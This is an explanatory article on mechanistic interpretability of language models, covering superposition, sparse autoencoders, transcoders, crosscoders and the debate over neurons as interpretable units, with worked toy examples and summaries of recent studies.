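# Explaining a language model's behaviour as a simple mathematical operation on sparse features

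## The aim of the method and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through many stages of arithmetic, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Engineers specify how the model learns, but nobody writes the procedure it learns to follow, which is spread across billions of learned parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that procedure from the model's internal numbers.

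The method explains one behaviour of a language model at a time. Researchers first split the model's internal activity into sparse features, which are patterns that are active on few inputs and that a person can often name. They then try to show that the behaviour can be explained as one simple operation on those features, such as a rotation, a dot product or a sum. When this succeeds, the explanation needs only a few variables and one formula instead of thousands of interacting parts.

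Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. In their catalogue of 10 million features for the model, they found groups that track how many characters the current line already holds and how wide the lines are, with a great many connections between the groups. A geometric description of how the model compares the two quantities was much shorter. In that description, certain components rotate one set of counts until it lines up with the other. They call the burden of the feature-by-feature account a "complexity tax", which the geometric description reduces. They add that finding such a description takes a lot of researcher time and is straightforward only when the researcher already knows which quantity to look for.

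Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define the goal of mechanistic interpretability as a succinct algorithm that explains how a model reaches its decisions on a task, but note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. An explanation of a model's behaviour as a simple operation on sparse features, called a *reduction* here, makes three claims: the model represents the stated variables, it combines them by the stated operation, and its output depends on the result.

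Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. For example, if a researcher can compute a quantity from a model's internal numbers, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in human vision, where experimenters can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Successful decoding also doesn't show what form the representation takes. In the line-breaking model, Gurnee and colleagues found that the character count lies on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, even though an ordinary linear regression predicts the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), which would suggest that the model stores it along a single straight line.

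The operation is harder to identify, because different procedures can give the same answers. Sun and Toneva illustrate this with the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A program can sort the list and compare it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order, or it can look for duplicates, since a list of ten with no repeats must contain every number. Sun and Toneva built 600 small networks from six such procedures, and all of them were at least 96% accurate. A researcher could not tell from the answers alone which networks sort. The claim about the output needs another kind of evidence, from experiments that change something inside the model and record the effect on its predictions.

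### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models use a design called the transformer. It first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. An *activation* is the vector a model holds at one layer while it processes one token.

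Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer L is simply a sum:

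stream after layer L = starting vector + everything the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to L have added

Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can more easily analyse what each one contributed. Rotating the stream's whole space and adjusting the surrounding parameters to match would give a model that behaves identically, so there is little reason to expect a single number in the stream, such as the 17th, to mean anything by itself. Directions in the space are more likely to be meaningful.

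The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) in each layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the longer list are the *neurons*, and there are typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. Neurons have a special status because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gave early researchers some reason to hope that each would have a meaning.

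*Attention heads* move information between tokens. Each head determines which tokens to copy from and what to copy. To choose the tokens, it computes one vector from the current token (the query) and one from each token it can look back to (the key), then takes the dot product of the query with every key. A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The head converts these scores into weights that sum to one. To determine what to copy, it applies a separate pair of matrices to the vectors at those tokens, then adds the weighted total to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are completely separable, so a researcher can study how queries match keys without knowing what the head copies. Several of the proposed formulas discussed later concern only this matching.

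After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

### From neurons to sparse sums of features

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected older kinds of language network by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Many other neurons made no sense. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a small transformer, a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. When it is active, an observer does not know which of the four triggers is responsible, so an explanation that relies on it is ambiguous too.

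The *superposition hypothesis* offers a possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. Language contains far more features worth tracking than a layer has dimensions, but any one passage involves only a few of them. A model could therefore give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly. When several features are active together, the overlap causes errors, called interference. If this happens rarely, the benefit of representing more features outweighs the errors. Each neuron then takes part in many directions, which makes it look polysemantic.

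Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained the networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. In one case, five features of differing importance had to pass through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. This depended on a ReLU at the output, which could remove small errors. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

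There is also a theoretical limit on how many features can be packed into a layer. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) considered a layer that stores m features, of which at most k are active at once, and required that a single dot product recover each feature's value to within a fixed error. They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that little improvement on this is possible. For a fixed k, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit, but doubling k for a fixed number of features roughly quadruples the dimensions required.

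These results show that superposition is possible and would be useful, but not that it explains what happens in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Two papers from 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found neurons more usable than researchers in 2022 had supposed.

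The working assumption that came out of this history is that an activation is approximately a sparse sum of feature directions. Bricken and colleagues write it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation and b is a constant offset. Each d is a *feature*, a fixed direction of length one, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. The set of directions is called a *dictionary*. It usually has many more entries than x has dimensions, and for any token nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers find the directions by training a small separate network to rebuild activations from a few active features.

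### A toy example in three dimensions

Suppose a layer has only three neurons, so that an activation is three numbers, and ignore the constant offset. One feature stands for "the text is in French" and has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Another stands for "inside a quotation" and has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). On a token within a French quotation, the French feature has strength 5 and the quotation feature has strength 10. The activation is

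5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 6, 8) = (3, 10, 8)

The middle neuron's value is 10, of which 4 comes from French and 6 from the quotation. Its value would also be 10 on a token with French at strength 12.5 and no quotation, so the neuron on its own is polysemantic.

Taking the dot product of the activation with the French direction estimates the French feature's strength as 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.8, but its true strength is 5. The extra 4.8 is interference from the quotation feature, which has strength 10 and whose direction has a dot product of 0.48 with the French direction. A reading direction that uses only the first neuron, multiplied by 5/3, removes this interference and gives exactly 5, because the quotation feature does not affect that neuron. For this reason, Garg and colleagues separate the direction in which a model writes a feature from the direction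 that best reads it. With four or more features in three dimensions, no set of reading directions can remove all the interference, so sparsity has to keep it small.

Sparsity also determines which sum the method chooses when several are possible. If we add two more features to the dictionary, with directions (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0), the same activation (3, 10, 8) also equals about 7.19 times the quotation feature plus 3.75 and 5.69 times the two new features, with no French feature. Both sums are correct, but the method chooses the one with two terms over the one with three because it assumes that few features are active at once. If that assumption is wrong for some part of a model, the dictionary will still return a sum with few terms.

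### Ablation and patching

Researchers can test whether a model's output depends on a feature by *ablation*, which means removing a component or direction and looking at what the model then gets wrong. In the toy example, ablating the quotation feature means subtracting (0, 6, 8), which leaves (3, 4, 0). Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected of a feature that helps to complete words like "let's".

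*Patching* replaces part of an activation with the value it has on another input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on such experiments, calls this an interchange intervention. If the quotation feature has strength 2 on another token, patching that value into the toy activation gives (3, 5.2, 1.6) and leaves everything else unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues patched features on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, saved the feature strengths, and wrote some of them into the original run. Swapping a fairly small number of features moved the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa sentence. They needed more swaps for the same effect when they used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

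Patching is especially useful for testing a formula because the experimenter can choose a value and predict a number. Suppose that in the toy model the score for a French closing quotation mark is 15. One researcher proposes that the score is the sum of the two strengths, 5 + 10, and another proposes that it is 0.3 times their product, which is also 15. Ablating the quotation feature lowers the score under either proposal, so an experimenter who records only that it fell learns that the feature matters but learns nothing about the operation. Patching the feature's strength to 2 distinguishes the proposals, because the score should be 7 under the sum and 3 under the product. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role, and ask researchers to state the operation in advance and derive predictions that a rival account would not share.

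A test like this can also produce a score. The experimenter applies many swaps to both the formula and the network and counts how often the two respond the same way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that, by convention, the formula is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% agreement and an approximate one below that, with the percentage giving the degree of approximation. This percentage covers only the swaps tested.

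Ablation and patching can both mislead. Hu and colleagues describe how briefly silencing one region of the zebra finch song system stops the birds from singing properly, yet they recover after permanent damage to the same region, because the sudden silencing had also disrupted regions further along. Language models show something like the reverse problem. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate, to varying degrees across inputs, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant. The outcome of patching can also change with the choice of the other input and the scoring method.

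### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a sparse sum comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field argued that certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented patches of an image as a result of a strategy of describing natural scenes with few active units. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), also by Olshausen and Field, examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, so that the elements must overlap. Dictionaries for language models also have more elements than dimensions. Signal-processing researchers developed methods for learning such codes over the following decade, and in 2021 Yun and colleagues applied one of these methods to the residual stream of a language model.

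The 2022 work on toy models gave interpretability researchers a reason to want these tools, because sparse coding is the natural way to separate features if models represent them as overlapping directions. Two groups published results within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. By an automated score, in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts from the description where it will be active, their features were easier to interpret than neurons or principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last one. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and examined one with 4,096 features closely.

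Those models are tiny by present standards, and the 2023 dictionaries are now of historical interest, but two remarks from that period are still relevant. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are actually composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they leaned towards the former because similar features appeared in different models. They also called the decomposition only a foothold, since it gave them a list of parts and they still had to work out how the parts combine to produce a model's behaviour.

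## Choosing a behaviour and a set of features

Before looking inside a model, researchers choose a behaviour to explain and a set of units for describing the model's activity. A poor choice of either can lead them to miss a simple operation or to infer one that does not exist.

### What makes a behaviour a good candidate

The model should perform the behaviour reliably. If it gives the right answer only some of the time, a researcher cannot tell whether one procedure sometimes fails or several compete, and the effect of an ablation is hard to separate from ordinary variation. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, studied the story opening "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which their small model continues with "eat" at a probability of 0.98. Because the starting probability was so high, any loss was easy to see. When they kept only 11 of the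 model's MLP neurons and set the rest to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability. To test more than one sentence, they repeated the search on 15 more openings, and 50 neurons or fewer were enough for 14 of them.

The behaviour should also be common in the model's training text. Training is less likely to produce a dedicated mechanism for a rare behaviour, and in the toy networks described earlier, the least important features got no direction at all. The dictionary also learns from a sample of text, so it may have no feature for a variable that rarely matters in that sample, even if the model represents that variable.

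Finally, a short program should be able to compute the correct answer. For line breaking, a script can count the characters in the current line and measure the width of the earlier lines in any text. The researcher then knows the true value of each candidate variable for as many examples as needed, and can predict what the model should do after a patch. No script can do this for tact or good judgement, so this requirement excludes much of what people would like to understand about language models.

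A model that adds correctly may never carry a one, so researchers can't infer its variables from the correct answer alone. Sparse dictionaries let them find the variables without assuming in advance what they are.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network that takes an activation x, turns it into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

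f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with x, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. The second line is the decoder, whose matrix W_dec has one column for each feature. These columns are the feature directions d from the previous section, and the decoder adds them up in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of offsets over a large number of activations to minimise

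loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the active features multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

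The other common way to get sparsity is *top-k*, where the encoder keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs only its first term. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe top-k autoencoders with a single-layer encoder and decoder as a common design in recent work.

The three-neuron example from the previous section shows how these parts fit together. The activation was (3, 10, 8), on a token within a French quotation. Suppose the dictionary has the French direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the quotation direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and a third direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) for something unrelated. Suppose also that training has produced the encoder rows (5/3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 5/4) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), with an offset of −6 for the third feature and no other offsets. The encoder then computes

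French: 5/3 × 3 = 5

quotation: 5/4 × 8 = 10

third feature: 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 − 6 = 1.2

With all three features active, the decoder returns (3.96, 10, 8.72), and the squared error is 0.96² + 0.72² = 1.44. Top-k with k = 2 removes the third feature, and the decoder then returns exactly (3, 10, 8).

The L1 penalty also favours the correct sum, which includes French. Its strengths, 5 and 10, add up to 15. The strengths in the previous section's alternative, a sum of three features without French, add up to about 16.6. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 1.5 and about 1.66, so the sum with French has the lower loss.

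Both methods distort feature strengths, which matters when looking for a formula. For the L1 penalty, suppose one feature is active with a true strength of 10, and λ = 1. Reporting 10 gives a loss of 0 + 10 = 10, while reporting 9.5 gives a lower loss of 0.25 + 9.5 = 9.75. In general, the penalty reduces the strength of a lone feature by λ/2, and a formula fitted to strengths from an L1 dictionary inherits this bias. Top-k avoids this bias but limits the number of features per token, so a dictionary with k = 2 must leave one out on a token that involves three.

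The *reconstruction error*, x − x̂, is whatever the decoder fails to rebuild, and in real models it is never zero. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that, even with the best autoencoders of that time, replacing one layer's activations with their rebuilt versions usually made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is two years old and rests on extrapolation, but it is still a reason to pay attention to errors that look small, since the missing part may contain the variable a researcher wants.

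### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model. It does not describe what an MLP does to that activation, which many behaviours depend on. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explains that it is hard to trace how a feature before an MLP influences a feature after it, because a single SAE feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function.

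A *transcoder* deals with this by imitating the MLP. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input x and has to predict the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Each transcoder feature has an input vector, which determines when the feature is active, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. If we ignore attention and rescaling, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its strength times the dot product of its output vector with the later feature's input vector. For example, if an earlier feature has strength 5 and output vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a later feature has input vector (0, 1, 0), the contribution is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The dot product is the same on every input, so the contribution varies only with the earlier feature's strength. Attribution graphs use contributions of this kind.

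A transcoder, however, replaces part of the model. If it computes the MLP's output differently from the MLP, a trace through its features describes the transcoder rather than the original model. A transcoder for an MLP also does not explain how attention heads come to attend to particular tokens.

Transcoders seem to have few other drawbacks. Mazur and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders with identical designs on three layers of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. The transcoders matched the SAEs or did slightly better on the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

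A *crosscoder* learns one shared set of features for several layers. Its encoder reads the activations x¹, x², and so on from all those layers, and its decoder rebuilds each of them separately:

f = ReLU(W_enc¹ x¹ + W_enc² x² + … + b_enc)

x̂ˡ = W_decˡ f + b_decˡ, for each layer l

The loss is the sum of every layer's reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty. A feature has a single strength on each token, shared across layers, but a different direction in each layer.

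A crosscoder suits quantities that persist in the residual stream. Separate SAEs on ten layers may learn ten copies of the same feature, while a crosscoder can learn it once, which leaves the researcher with fewer parts to explain. But because the encoder reads all the layers together, the strength of a feature does not show which layer computed it. The lengths of the feature's directions in the different layers may suggest which one did, and ablation can test this.

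Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two models instead of two layers. If a feature's decoder vector is close to zero for one model, the feature may be something that only the other model represents.

### A test on a model with known units

All these tools return a list of features whether or not the model uses anything like them, and in an ordinary model there are no known correct features to check the list against. Korznikov and colleagues built a language model whose correct features are known, and used it in October 2026 to compare SAEs with transcoders.

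The paper's model is a five-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a top-k step lets only eight be active on any token. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, which the paper calls value vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 random neurons, then used it to judge whether the neuron would be active on new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a conventional model that predicts text equally well, and 50% for guessing.

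For the comparison, Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder to reconstruct the output of the middle layer's MLP. Each had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, as in the true MLP. To score each tool, they matched every true value vector with the closest learned direction and averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

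The transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. Its average similarity to the true value vectors was 0.709, compared with the SAE's 0.465. The closest match to a given vector among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so the SAE had learned something about the true units, but not much.

The SAE's result is surprising because the sparse-sum assumption behind SAEs was exactly true in this test, and the SAE could have found the true value vectors. It instead found other directions that reconstructed the output to within a few per cent. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has the right features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the transcoder did better because it had to reproduce how the output depends on the input, which rules out many wrong solutions.

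They also checked whether the transcoder had outperformed the SAE only because it has the same form as their MLP. When they changed the number of active features to 4 or 16, or used two other sparsity rules, the transcoder no longer matched the MLP exactly, but its similarity score was always at least 1.5 times the SAE's.

The test is limited because its model is tiny, handles only simple stories, and has no features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. The model's MLPs are also sparse by design, unlike those of ordinary models. The researchers gave both tools the correct dictionary size, which nobody knows for a real model. Even with that help, the transcoder's learned directions had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The result is a good reason to prefer transcoders for describing what an MLP does, but it does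 not bear directly on the residual stream, where there is no single component to imitate.

### Finding variables and measuring them

A researcher who already knows which variable to look for can use a *probe*, which is simpler than a dictionary. A probe is a small model, often a linear or logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to predict that variable from activations.

Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple methods of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers on activations from Gemma-2-9B. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the activations directly, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and found that four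 simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and further training were also better than the SAE at making the model talk about a chosen concept. After these results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all occur on tasks in which the researcher names the concept at the start. An SAE has an obvious disadvantage there, because its features are computed from the activation and cannot contain more information than the activation does. In the successes they review, the researcher is looking for unknown concepts, such as those that predict that readers will click on a headline, or those a model represents while it adds two numbers. A probe cannot find these concepts because it has to be trained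 on one chosen in advance, whereas an SAE's dictionary provides a list of candidates that nobody had to specify.

This argument is about comparative advantage, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have begun to do better on known concepts too. It suits the search for simple operations because researchers seldom know at the start of a study how a model represents the relevant quantities. Gurnee and colleagues' first attempt to explain line breaking, which relied on probes, failed. Once researchers have found a feature family in the dictionary that seems to track, for instance, the number of characters in a line, they can use a probe to measure that number on thousands of examples, more easily and often more accurately than with the features. Starting with the dictionary matters because a probe can succeed on a quantity that the model never uses.

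### The case for using neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that learned features are often unnecessary because a model's own neurons are clear enough. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that reading neurons directly requires no second trained model. Researchers can also remove the neurons they name and repeat the reading on another version of the model. A dictionary of learned features gives up these advantages. Two training runs can also return different features, and a larger dictionary can split one feature into several.

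Neurons in most current models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. Each computes two dot products with its input, passes one through a nonlinear function that acts as a gate, and multiplies the result by the other. Its activation can therefore be positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers often treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron, or *poles*, as separate units.

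In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with more modern architectural choices, at the same size and on the same data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones.

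The essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. The triggers would look unrelated to someone who saw only the final neuron.

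Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. This is a serious weakness, because the dispute is largely about whether a neuron's triggers belong together, and anyone who looks hard enough can connect many pairs of triggers. The "iy" case is convincing because Cammarata describes how the neuron grew during training. To support a count of 90%, raters would have to apply a rule fixed in advance.

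Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic tests in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, where each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They first set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

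Next they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's activations from its description also reversed some of the damage from ablating it, reaching 73% of the most that such a simulation could reverse.

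These are strong results for the strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range, and that the neurons' descriptions are less precise outside those extremes. They also accept that some neurons do respond to unrelated things. Passages that nearly activate a neuron would test its description harder than random text, which is an easy comparison. Weak activations may also matter in a study of one behaviour, because a sum can depend on many small terms.

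inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep on a token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. As the models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell, but the number rose. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase was much smaller in another family, Granite, at 1.4 times. Goodfire's test had also left one expert untouched, the one that is active on every token. With its neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, although a different way of ranking them reduced this to 12%.

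A description of everything a model does on a token, with its 286,000 parts, is not simple, but a single behaviour may need far fewer. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be small and faithful to the model, and one account of addition in Llama-3.1-8B uses only 28 neurons.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the texts used in Goodfire's experiments. testingthewaters asks whether the descriptions would still predict a neuron's activity on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on nonsense, or on text written to defeat the model's safeguards. A description that works on ordinary text may only summarise what that text usually contains.

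### What neurons write

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looks at what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most work on polysemantic neurons looks at the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs because it is active both on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and on one about a password-cracking tool. The answers are John and John the Ripper, and the neuron raises the score for "John" in both cases.

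Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output vector with the *J-lens*, or Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many tokens to estimate which words a vector in a middle layer tends to promote. The researchers tested the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

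The finding covers only what a neuron adds "at once", in a single case, so a neuron that contributes one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative could still count as clear. The J-lens is also an average, so it may miss a specific use that a later layer makes of the same vector in one context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy values that corrupt this average, and they built a version that discards most of them.

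Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the researchers could interpret the neurons individually, but they would still need to find the operation that combines them.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore have the same disadvantage as SAE features when the concept is known and labels exist.

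### Whether superposition is real

Clear neurons would not refute superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is different from polysemanticity. A model could have fairly clear neurons and still pack many overlapping directions into its residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream carries information for every layer, so it needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons would produce too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. This view rests on plausibility arguments and work on toy models, but it would explain why both sides have evidence.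 If it is right, researchers could use neurons to describe what an MLP computes but would still need learned directions to describe what passes between layers.

Other researchers hold that superposition affects neurons too. Before Goodfire's papers appeared, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that ample evidence suggests networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. An older result bears on Cammarata's claim that better architectures produce cleaner neurons. Anthropic's *softmax linear units* described a change to the function inside each neuron that made many more neurons understandable, but the researchers found signs that it did so partly by hiding other features. An audit that counts understandable neurons would miss those features.

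The most direct recent evidence comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs, which has 8,192. As superposition predicts, most of the activity associated with a given sparse neuron was concentrated in about 20 neurons of the smaller network, but each neuron in the smaller network drew on about 150 sparse ones. For example, one neuron in the smaller network mixed body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time.

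This result also seems to contradict Cammarata, who found that smaller image models had broader neurons, not mixed ones. The results may differ because Korznikov and colleagues trained their small network only to reproduce a larger network's outputs, so it could not replace several narrow concepts with one broad concept unless the outputs stayed close. A model that learns from data doesn't have this constraint. The experiment therefore shows that compression can cause mixing, but not how much this happens in ordinary training.

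Even networks that use superposition may use it only in part. *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* describes a small network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames. It partly used the overlapping scheme the researchers had predicted, but some of its neurons followed a different strategy without superposition. The researchers then built a network that used only this second strategy, and two neurons were enough to memorise any number of pairs. A network without superposition can therefore store more facts than it has neurons, so counting the facts a model knows cannot settle the dispute.

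### Which dictionaries are available

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computing power, so many studies start with a published one. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) provides SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope (2024) provides SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the addition example. For tests against known units, Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models they trained, which vary in width and sparsity.

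Researchers who prefer neurons need descriptions of them but not a dictionary. Goodfire has published an atlas of neurons, and Shone and Dunlap used existing automated descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These descriptions can mislead. For example, the one for the "John" neuron covers only when it activates and does not mention John.

Outside researchers have no such choice for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the line-breaking example. They cannot train a second dictionary on it or inspect its neurons, because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters.

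## Tracing which features produce the behaviour

A dictionary lists candidate features, but a single token can activate hundreds of them, and most have little to do with the behaviour under study. To find the ones that matter, researchers trace influence backwards from the model's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed how to do this through MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach into the *attribution graph*, a diagram that shows which features raised or lowered other features and the final output on a single prompt.

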